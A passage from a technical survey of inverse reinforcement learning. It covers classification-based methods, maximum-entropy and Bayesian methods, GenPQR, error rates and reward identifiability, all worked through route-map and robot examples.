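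Klein added a second task, the mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The demonstrations never showed the car near the goal but moving away from it, while the tests started anywhere. Klein compared SCIRL with a support vector machine and relative-entropy IRL, a probabilistic method that replaces the forward solver with random transitions. With only 30 expert transitions, SCIRL did better than either of the other methods did with up to 300. Once the data contained at least one complete trajectory, SCIRL's policy was nearly as good as the expert's.

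Relative-entropy IRL also learned from 1,000 short random trajectories. SCIRL found its reward without them, but the solver used them to turn either reward into a policy. Both tasks also suit the heuristic, because the expert receives positive reward for speed on the highway and for reaching the goal in mountain car, and a single wrong action usually loses little time.

### The cascaded method: classifying first, then regressing a reward

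SCIRL requires a linear classifier and an estimate of the feature expectations. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) removed both requirements in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, CSI, trains an ordinary classifier on the expert's actions, then works out which reward would justify the classifier's scores.

Under an optimal policy, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, normally serves to compute action values from rewards. CSI reverses it. If q(s, a) is the classifier's score function, then the reward

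r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, makes q the optimal action-value function. The classifier's policy, which picks the action with the highest score, is then optimal for this reward by construction.

The expectation depends on the dynamics, which the learner may not know. CSI therefore computes a noisy sample of the reward, q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′), for each recorded transition and fits a regression to the samples. The user can choose any score-based classifier and any regression method. The recorded transitions should include actions that the expert would not take. If they don't, Klein again uses a heuristic, assigning every untried action a reward 1 below the lowest sample.

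CSI has a similar guarantee to SCIRL's. The expert's average shortfall under the learned reward is at most

1/(1 − γ) · ( ε_c Δq + ε_R (1 + C′) ),

where Δq is the largest difference between the scores of two actions in the same state, and ε_R is the error of the regression. The coefficient C′ considers only the optimal policy for the learned reward instead of all sequences of policies, so it is smaller than C, and it multiplies only the regression error. The error in the feature expectations, which Klein regards as the hardest term to control in SCIRL's bound, is gone. However, ε_c is now the error of a classifier that has no information about the dynamics, and it may be much larger than SCIRL's.

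The scores are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to the scores of all the actions in a state leaves the classifier's choices unchanged but changes the reward that CSI derives from them. This change is potential shaping, which is harmless if the regression can represent it, but a regression on a few features usually can't. On the route map, suppose that the classifier gives R a score 1 higher than M and G. Each route is a single decision with nothing after it, so the reward samples equal the scores. A least-squares fit to the cell counts, with no constant term, gives the following rewards.

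| Scores of R, M and G | Reward per road cell | Reward per grass cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0, −1, −1 | −0.02 | −0.38 |

All three rewards lead to R. The first rewards road and penalizes grass, the second rewards both surfaces, and the third penalizes grass 23 times as heavily as road. The demonstration and the classifier's decisions are the same in all three cases.

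In Klein's experiments, CSI performed about as well as SCIRL. On the mountain car, CSI was clearly better with 10 expert transitions, and there was no significant difference with 30 or more. On the highway, CSI had a small but statistically significant lead with 49 or more. Its first step there was the same kind of classifier that had driven poorly when it simply chose the highest-scoring action, but the scores were evidently informative enough to produce a good reward. The agent trained on CSI's reward also benefited from a forward solver with the full dynamics.

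Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, went on to remove the final forward problem as well. They train the classifier and penalise the reward that its scores imply in a single step, by adding

(λ/N) Σ | q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) |

to the large-margin objective, with the sum running over N recorded transitions. The penalty favours scores that a sparse reward could explain, and the classifier's own choices serve as the policy. The learner builds its score function from many small decision trees, so the user doesn't have to select features, which Piot and colleagues consider a drawback of SCIRL. In exchange, the objective is no longer convex, and training may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

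## Maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods: treating the expert as noisy

A driver who normally keeps to the road will sometimes cut across the grass, through haste, carelessness or a reason the features don't record. Margin methods treat such trips as slack or classification error, which limits their influence but ignores how people make mistakes. In a 2007 workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues proposed modelling the noise instead. They assumed that the expert takes good routes often, poor routes rarely and terrible routes almost never, and the learner estimates from the data how quickly these frequencies fall as routes get worse. The frequency of a mistake then helps the learner infer the reward, because it indicates how bad the expert considers that mistake.

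### The maximum-entropy distribution over routes

The full paper of 2008 starts from feature matching. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so that the expert's choices alone determine the route. Write f(p) again for the feature totals of route p, and f̄ for their average over the demonstrations. The learner looks for a probability P(p) for every route such that

Σₚ P(p) f(p) = f̄.

Many distributions usually satisfy this condition, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever mixture their search builds. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σₚ P(p) log P(p), which spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favour some routes without justification from the feature averages. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also justify the choice by noting that the maximum-entropy distribution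 minimises the learner's expected log loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

To find it, attach a multiplier w to the feature condition and a multiplier c to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(p) to zero gives

−log P(p) − 1 + w · f(p) + c = 0,

and therefore

P(p) = exp(w · f(p)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σₚ exp(w · f(p)).

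The multipliers w act as reward weights. Two routes with the same total reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

The learner still has to find w. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

ℓ(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w),

and differentiating log Z(w) produces the model's own average feature totals, so

∇ℓ(w) = f̄ − Σₚ P(p) f(p).

The gradient of ℓ is the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the model's. Since ℓ is concave, gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum, and at the maximum the difference is zero. An agent that draws its routes from the fitted model therefore matches the expert's feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to it.

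There are far too many routes to add up one by one, but a recursion computes the sum. Working backwards from the goal, the learner calculates for each state s

Z(s) = exp(r(s)) · Σₐ Z(next state after a).

This is ordinary planning with a sum in place of the maximum. Each action's share of the sum is its probability, and a forward pass with these probabilities gives the expected number of visits to each state. Loops can make the sum infinite even if every reward is negative. On a grid with four moves per cell, the number of paths grows about fourfold with each step, so the reward in each cell has to be about −log 4 ≈ −1.39 or lower to keep the sum finite.

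### Occasional mistakes on the route map

Suppose the expert makes 100 trips across the field and takes R on 90 of them, M on 5 and G on 5. The averages are 5.55 road cells and 0.25 grass cells. Write a and b for the reward weights of a road cell and a grass cell. The model has to make R 18 times as probable as each of the other routes, so

6a − (3a + 2b) = log 18 ≈ 2.89 and 6a − 3b = 2.89.

The solution is a = −0.96 and b = −2.89. The penalty for grass is three times the penalty for road, which is the true ratio. No method in the earlier sections recovered this ratio from demonstrations on this map. The size of the weights measures how consistently the expert prefers low-penalty routes, so a more careless expert with the same preferences would produce smaller weights in the same ratio.

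Maximum-margin planning learns nothing from the mistakes here. With nonnegative costs, a small penalty on the weights and a loss that counts cells off the demonstrated route, it learns a cost of 0 for road and 1 for grass from these 100 trips. It learns exactly the same costs when all 100 trips use R, because the ten detours add to the slack but are too few to change the solution.

An agent that plans with the maximum-entropy weights can also do better than the expert. It always takes R, at a true cost of 6, whereas the expert's trips average 6.3.

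The estimate depends heavily on a few rare trips, however.

| Trips on R, M, G | Road weight | Grass weight | Grass cost ÷ road cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | −0.96 | −2.89 | 3.0 |
| 90, 7, 3 | −0.29 | −1.71 | 6.0 |
| 90, 3, 7 | −1.70 | −4.25 | 2.5 |
| 100, 0, 0 | no finite solution | no finite solution | undetermined |

Even when M and G are equally likely, ten mistakes split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

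If every trip uses R, the weights grow without limit, because the model always gives M and G some probability and larger weights always fit the data better. A small penalty on the squared length of w stops the growth. As the penalty shrinks, the weights approach the direction (3, −2), which rewards the vehicle for every road cell. SCIRL's weights on the same map, 0.23 and −0.15, point in the same direction. When the expert makes no mistakes, the probabilistic model thus reduces to a margin method and has the same defect.

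### A hard maximum and a soft one

Neu and Szepesvári wrote five inverse reinforcement learning algorithms in a common form, as ways of minimising a measure of dissimilarity between the demonstrations and the behaviour that a reward produces. For a single demonstrated route e, with w as reward weights, and leaving out penalties on w, two of the measures are

maximum-margin planning: maxₚ [ w · f(p) + L(p) ] − w · f(e),

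maximum entropy: log Σₚ exp( w · f(p) ) − w · f(e).

The measure for maximum-margin planning is the structured hinge loss, written with rewards instead of costs. The maximum-entropy model drops the loss L and replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth function that exceeds the maximum by at most log n for n alternatives. Dividing the rewards by a temperature τ inside the exponential and multiplying the logarithm by τ changes this bound to τ log n, so the soft maximum approaches the hard one as τ goes to zero.

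In its update, maximum-margin planning subtracts the features of one route from the expert's, while the maximum-entropy model subtracts an average over all routes. A planner such as A* can find the one route by searching a small part of the map, but computing the average requires a pass over every state that a plausible route might cross. However, the maximum-entropy model also gives probabilities, such as how likely a driver is to use a given street. Its unpenalised fit does not depend on the units of the features. If the designer counts grass in half-cells instead of cells, the weight per half-cell is half as large. Neu and Szepesvári note that the projection method, multiplicative weights and maximum-margin planning lack this property. They also call it "somewhat disputable" whether the maximum-entropy method is inverse reinforcement learning at all, since its objective does not involve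 optimal policies.

Their own experiments trained parsers on a standard collection of newspaper sentences and took about 30,000 hours of processor time. Maximum-margin planning, maximum entropy and a method called policy matching were significantly better than the projection method, multiplicative weights and the perceptron. On a single test set, policy matching reduced the error by 26% and maximum entropy by 21%, but the difference between them was not significant under cross-validation. In these experiments, treating the expert as noisy had no clear advantage over using a margin, though sentences annotated by linguists probably contain less noise than drivers' behaviour.

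### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have random outcomes, the expert controls only part of the path. Ziebart and colleagues' first paper handled this with an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of its transitions. The approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. For example, an expert might choose between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of +2 or −2 with equal chances. The safe action scores e⁰ = 1 and the gamble scores ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 79% of the time, although the two actions have the same average reward.

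Maximising the plain entropy of whole paths also favours actions with random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices. When rewards are equal, an action whose outcome is a coin toss receives a bonus of log 2 and becomes twice as probable as an action with a certain outcome.

The remedy, which Ziebart and others introduced in 2010, is to count only the entropy of the choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

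E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. The learner maximises causal entropy among the policies that match the expert's feature expectations. The multipliers again turn out to be reward weights, and for discounted problems without a time limit the solution satisfies

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

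These are the usual equations for optimal values, but with a soft maximum in the second line. In the example above, both actions have Q = 0, so each has probability one half. Training alternates between solving these equations for the current w and moving w along the remaining feature gap. When the dynamics are deterministic, the method is the same as the original one.

Economists derived the same equations from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent observes and the researcher does not. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that shocks with a standard Gumbel distribution, shifted to have mean zero, lead to the same action values and the same policy as the entropy model. No amount of behavioural data can therefore distinguish the two explanations.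 The expert's ten detours may have been mistakes, or they may have been the best choice because the road was flooded on those days.

### Bayesian IRL: a distribution over rewards

The maximum-entropy model returns one set of weights, even if many others fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead compute a probability for every reward function. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and assume that, under reward R, the expert takes action a in state s with probability

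P(a | s, R) = exp( α Q*(s, a, R) ) / Σₐ′ exp( α Q*(s, a′, R) ).

Here Q* is the ordinary optimal action value, with a hard maximum over later actions, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these probabilities for all the observed actions. Because the prior is explicit, a designer can specify, for example, that most rewards are near zero or that neighbouring states have similar rewards.

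Suppose that on the route map a road cell has a cost of 1, a grass cell has a cost of 2.1, 3 or 500 with equal prior probability, and α is 1.

| Evidence | Grass costs 2.1 | Grass costs 3 | Grass costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One trip on R | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Ten trips on R | 0.1% | 28% | 72% |
| Ten trips on R, one on G | 2% | 98% | 0% |

Perfect behaviour favours the most extreme cost, and a single trip across the grass rules it out.

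An agent that has to act can use the average of this distribution. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward. This holds because a policy's value is linear in the reward. After ten trips on R, the mean cost of grass is about 361, so the vehicle keeps to the road on the second map from the first section, where it can cross either 10 cells of road or 3 of grass. After the trip on G, the mean is just under 3, so the vehicle crosses the grass, as the expert would.

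For realistic problems, the learner has to sample rewards instead of listing them. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the space of rewards and accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of the new reward's probability to the current one's. It keeps the current optimal policy and replans only when a step makes that policy suboptimal. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps for N states, but only if the rewards are no larger than about 1/N. With α fixed, rewards this small let the demonstrations change the odds between any two rewards only by a bounded factor, so the theorem doesn't cover highly informative data.

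The paper's formula for the posterior also leaves out the sum in the denominator above, although that sum depends on R. With a uniform prior, the formula as written would make the most probable reward function the one that gives every state the highest allowed reward. Ramachandran and Amir also state, without a proof, that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The program's penalty on the absolute size of rewards corresponds to such a prior, but its margin term matches the likelihood less closely, because each extra unit of margin counts equally in the program but adds less and less to the likelihood.

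In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The tests used two deliberately imperfect experts, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Ng and Russell's algorithm was not designed for such experts. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had so far worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

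### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues compared a margin method, the Bayesian model of actions and the maximum-entropy model on routes driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They recorded the drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Each segment had features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. They trained the models on 20% of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination.

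| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based (Bayesian IRL) | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure. It assigned a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. Its margins in route prediction were modest, though, and a rule that picks the fastest road gets 72% of the distance right. To save time, the researchers restricted the maximum-entropy model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths.

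The two probabilistic models differ because the maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole routes, while the action-based model assigns them to the choices at each fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model has two equally good options at A, so it gives the lone route one half and each of the others one quarter. On the way back from B to A, the roads branch differently, so these probabilities change. In an action-based model, the route with the highest reward may not even be the most probable. A soft maximum avoids this problem because it adds log 2 to the value of the road that leads to the fork, which restores that road's probability to two thirds.

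### GenPQR: a classifier, a normalisation and one Bellman equation

Fitting a maximum-entropy model requires a pass of soft planning for each weight update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) removes this inner loop, much as SCIRL and CSI did for the margin methods. Its method, GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward), starts with a classifier that outputs π(a | s), the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

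The logarithm of these probabilities is already a valid reward. With r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the soft value of every state is

log Σₐ exp( log π(a | s) ) = log 1 = 0,

so nothing later matters, and the soft-optimal policy is π itself. All other rewards that produce π differ from this one by potential shaping. The learner needs an extra condition to choose among them, and GenPQR makes the designer state it openly. The designer names a reference policy ν and a function g, and requires the average reward under ν to equal g(s) in every state:

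Σₐ ν(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Economists often use a special case in which one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, has a known reward. With the condition in place, the learner solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σₐ′ ν(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

and returns

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ ν(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The equation for Q evaluates the fixed policy ν and involves no maximisation, so standard regression methods can solve it from recorded transitions. CSI also inverts a Bellman equation after training a classifier, but its reward depends on arbitrary constants in the classifier's scores. Probabilities contain no such constants because they must add up to 1.

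Each route on the field map is a single decision with nothing after it, so the Q equation has no future term. If the designer knows that R has a reward of −6, the 90, 5 and 5 trips give M and G a reward of −6 − 2.89 = −8.89 each, close to the true −9. If the designer wrongly sets R's reward to zero, M and G get −2.89 each. The differences between routes are the same in both cases, so the condition does not affect which route the vehicle prefers on this map. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that log π alone is sufficient for comparing policies under fixed dynamics.

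Their error bound has a term for each of the two steps. Measured as root-mean-square errors over the expert's data,

error in r ≤ √C₁ · [ error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂ / (1 − γ)) · error in log π ].

C₁ is the largest ratio of ν(a | s) to π(a | s), and C₂ is C₁ multiplied by two ratios, each at least 1, that compare how often states occur. The bound therefore depends heavily on the reference policy ν. If the anchor is an action that the expert takes 5% of the time in some state, C₁ is at least 20, and with γ = 0.9 the bound multiplies the error in log π by at least 184. If ν is the expert's own policy and the states are equally well covered, it multiplies the error by 10. Using the expert's policy requires the designer to know the expert's average reward in each state, perhaps from a separate set of recorded outcomes. The logarithm also causes problems when π(a | s) is close to zero, so an almost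 perfect expert is hard to learn from here as well.

DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and others, takes the same approach with a fixed anchor action, but it learns a value function only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor, while GenPQR can use all transitions. Van der Laan and colleagues compared the two in DeepPQR's simulated environment, using the same estimated policy for both and 100 runs per setting.

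| Trajectories | Anchor's share of actions | DeepPQR, squared error | GenPQR, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The difference in error is largest when anchor actions are scarce and small when they are plentiful. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR also took about 30% less time in the settings shown in the table. The environment has deterministic transitions and an anchor action whose true reward is zero, and the comparison omits a directly fitted maximum-entropy model, so the experiment mainly supports using all the transitions.

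### How fast the error falls with more data

Earlier guarantees for entropy-regularised methods bounded the error at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves this to 1/n for linear rewards, both for the squared error in the weights and for the excess divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over trajectories. The result holds even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly, in which case the learner approaches the best available ones. If the dynamics are deterministic and some weights do reproduce the expert, a lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

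The theorem's measure of error in the weights largely discounts changes that hardly affect behaviour, so individual weights can remain uncertain even after many demonstrations. After 100 trips on the route map, the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.54 for the road weight of −0.96 and 1.0 for the grass weight of −2.89. Reducing both errors to a tenth of these values takes 10,000 trips.

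The learner can maximise the probability of the expert's actions, or it can match feature expectations by the causal-entropy method. Both lead to the same reward if the dynamics are deterministic or the data are unlimited. With random dynamics and limited data, chance outcomes in the demonstrations distort the feature averages, and the likelihood of the actions is no longer a concave function of the weights, so it may be hard to maximise. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this case, even for small tables of states.

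Without linear features, learning is slower. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a two-step method similar to GenPQR. It estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood and then selects, from all the rewards that would produce that policy, the one with the smallest mean square. From N consecutive transitions, the squared error falls like

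N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions of the state and β measures how smooth the action values are. With β = 2, ten times as much data divides the error by 4.6 in two dimensions but only by 1.9 in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related problem, in which the learner already knows the shaping term, so a cleverer estimator is unlikely to escape the slowdown without stronger assumptions about the reward. The bound also assumes that the method can carry out the second step exactly. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to approximate that step from the same data, which adds further errors.

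## Which reward to choose when many fit

More demonstrations make an estimated reward more precise, but they can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. The choice between them matters once the environment changes. The true costs of 1 per road cell and 3 per grass cell explain the expert's trip on route R as well as the projection method's reward weights of 6 and −3 do. Suppose the vehicle then comes to a new field, where it can follow 12 cells of road or cross 3 cells of grass. The grass is better under the true costs, with a total cost of 9 against 12, but the road is better under the projection method's weights, with a total reward of 72 against −9.

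Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their decisions when a government changes its policy. Past behaviour is then a poor guide to future behaviour, so a forecaster needs to know what people are trying to achieve.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

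Constant rewards, including zero, always fit, and so do some rewards that only restate the expert's policy. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note in *Offline Inverse RL* that a reward of 0 for the expert's action in each state and −1 for any other action always makes the expert optimal. This reward contains no more information than a list of the expert's actions, and an agent that optimises it in a new environment just repeats them.

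The learner also can't determine the scale of the reward from a perfect expert, but it can from a noisy expert whose noise level it knows.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can take any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

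without affecting the best policy. To see why, add up the discounted changes along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and the leftover term after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

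Suppose a designer adds 5 to the vehicle's reward for every metre it moves towards the goal and subtracts 5 for every metre it moves away. Without discounting, every route to the goal receives the same total bonus, 5 times the initial distance in metres. A reward that is linear in features marking cells as road or grass can't express this bonus, because it treats all road cells alike. Choosing a few features therefore removes much of the ambiguity before learning starts, provided they are the right features.

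Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change other than scaling and shaping can change which policy is best in some environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the proof needed an assumption about the dynamics, and Jenner and others weakened that assumption in 2022. Skalse and Abate show that scaling and shaping together correspond exactly to multiplying a trajectory's return by a positive number and adding a constant.

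Many more rewards fit a perfect expert in a single known environment than in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the rewards that fit in a single environment. Each can be built by choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state, giving the expert's action the reward Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and giving every rejected action less than the same formula yields for that action. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward has 500 entries. The method leaves 100 state values free, along with 400 gaps, which are the amounts by which the rejected actions' rewards fall below the formula. The expert's choices determine only that these gaps are positive.

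Behaviour also reveals little about the rewards in places the expert never visits. If the expert declines a shortcut through a swamp, the swamp's penalty could be anything from just large enough to deter the expert to infinite. If no useful route passes near the swamp, it could even carry a small reward. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as leaving the expert's path to collect them is never better than staying on it. A noisy expert eventually tries every action, so this freedom remains only in places that nobody can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to continuous states and actions. For an entropy-regularised expert in a fixed environment, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never occur.

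### What a noisy expert reveals

Cao and colleagues consider an expert who maximises reward plus λ times causal entropy, and they suppose that the learner knows the expert's policy π exactly. For every function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The formula rearranges the causal-entropy equations from the last section. The policy determines the first term but does not constrain v. Setting v to zero gives log π, the reward GenPQR starts from, and every other choice of v gives a shaped version of that reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, the policy has 400 independent probabilities, which leaves 100 of the reward's 500 entries free. A noisy expert is therefore far more informative than a perfect one, if the noise has this form.

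The robot with the corridor and the charging dock shows what remains open. From either place, turning left leads to the dock and turning right leads to the corridor. Suppose that λ = 1 and the robot turns left 90% of the time in both places. Apart from a constant, every reward that fits consists of an amount x for being at the dock and an amount y for turning left. The robot has the same options in both places, so the dock is worth exactly x more than the corridor. Turning left therefore gains y now and γx later, and the observed odds of nine to one require

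y + γx = log 9 ≈ 2.20.

There is one equation for two unknowns. With γ = 0.9, the reward may be entirely for the dock (x = 2.44, y = 0), entirely for turning left (x = 0, y = 2.20), or split between the two. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate rewards from preferences about the future as the basic challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state, then y = 0 and x must be 2.44. The perfect robot in the first section showed only that the dock was at least as good as the corridor. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this kind of identification, which fails, for example, if the agent always alternates between two groups of states, because adding c in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other has no effect on the total. There may also be no state-only reward that fits, as would happen if the robot turned left 90%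 of the time in the corridor but 80% at the dock.

### A second horizon or a second environment

A learner that doesn't assume a state-only reward can look for a second equation. Suppose it also observes the robot with a discount factor of 0.5, perhaps because the robot now has an even chance of being switched off after each move. A robot rewarded for reaching the dock now turns left only 77% of the time, because later rewards count for less, while a robot rewarded for turning left still does so 90% of the time. The observed frequency gives y + 0.5x, which together with the first equation determines x and y.

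Changing the dynamics also works. If a left turn leads to the dock half the time and to the corridor otherwise, the robot whose reward favors the dock turns left 75% of the time, and the other robot turns left 90% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations generally fix the reward up to a constant. Let one environment have discount factor γ and expected next value E, and let the other have γ̃ and Ẽ. The two environments must be different enough that the equations

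w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a

hold only if w or w̃ is constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping term in one of the environments. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails if a shaping in one environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as a shaping in the other.

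In practice, the environments need to differ more than slightly. The robot that likes the dock turns left 90.0% of the time with a discount factor of 0.9 and 89.8% of the time with 0.89. An observer would need about 18,000 moves to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the reward is sensitive to estimation errors when the system of equations is close to singular.

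A deadline can replace the second environment. On its last move, the robot has no later moves to consider, so the learner can infer y alone from its odds. From the odds one move earlier, the learner can infer y + γx. If the reward does not change over time and the learner knows the value of ending in each state, it can identify the reward from how behaviour changes near the deadline. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 moves are enough when the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves.

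Parts of the reward can remain unidentifiable however many experts the learner observes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for environments with exogenous variables, which change regardless of what the agent does. For example, a robot may prefer sunny days, but it can't affect the weather, so its behaviour never reveals the preference. Not knowing the preference does no harm as long as the weather stays beyond the robot's control.

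### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. They group all the rewards that would produce the same data, then check whether the rewards in a group all give the same result when used for the intended purpose. If they do, the learner can pick any of them.

The learner can usually use any reward that fits the demonstrations if it will plan in the environment where the expert acted. Given unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, demonstrations from a perfect, Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy expert contain enough information to compute an optimal policy there. Turning left is the robot's better action under every reward on the line y + 0.9x = 2.20, so the learner doesn't need to choose between them.

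Rewards that fit the same demonstrations often lead to different behavior when used to plan in a different environment. Suppose someone moves the dock to the other side, so that the robot must turn right to reach it. A planner with x = 2.44 and y = 0 turns right and reaches the dock. A planner with x = 0 and y = 2.20 keeps turning left and ends up in the corridor.

If the reward can depend on the next state, there is a further ambiguity. When an action's outcome is a fair coin toss, a reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of +10 for heads and −10 for tails, so behaviour can't distinguish them. If the coin later lands heads 90% of the time, the action is worth 0 under the first reward and 8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any expected value. This result no longer holds if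 the reward depends only on the state and action, but shaping can still cause a failure, as it does for the robot when the dock moves.

Such results rule out a guarantee for every new environment, but success in a particular one is still possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment, although the reward remains uncertain.

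### Do the tie-breaking rules add knowledge?

Most methods return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find no general consensus on which rule to use. A rule can add knowledge about the expert or simply make the answer unique.

The new field separates the two. A demonstration there, in which the expert crosses the 3 cells of grass, requires 3b ≤ 12a, where a and b are again the costs of road and grass. Together with the first demonstration, this gives

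2a ≤ b ≤ 4a.

Grass now costs between two and four times as much as road. The cost of road, a, also can't be negative, since 2a would then be greater than 4a. Zero costs for both surfaces still fit.

The table gives the ratio of grass cost to road cost that each of four rules selects when the expert makes no mistakes. The first two rules don't allow negative costs.

| Rule | First map only | Both maps |
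|---|---|---|
| Widest total margin (Ng and Russell) | road is free | 2 |
| Smallest weights, margin scaled by loss (maximum-margin planning) | road is free | 2.4 |
| Smallest weights, margin of 1 (SCIRL) | road is rewarded | 3 |
| Maximum entropy with a vanishing penalty on the weights | road is rewarded | 3 |

After the first map alone, all four rules would send the vehicle along the 12 cells of road. After both maps, they all give ratios between 2 and 4, and the differences come from the rules. Maximizing the total margin gives a ratio of 2, at which R and G tie on the first map, because this gains more margin on the second map than it loses on the first. The last two rows match the true ratio of 3 by chance. If the new field had 10 cells of road, a margin of 1 would give 2.67. The learner can't infer how the expert feels about grass from any of these preferences about margins or weight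 sizes.

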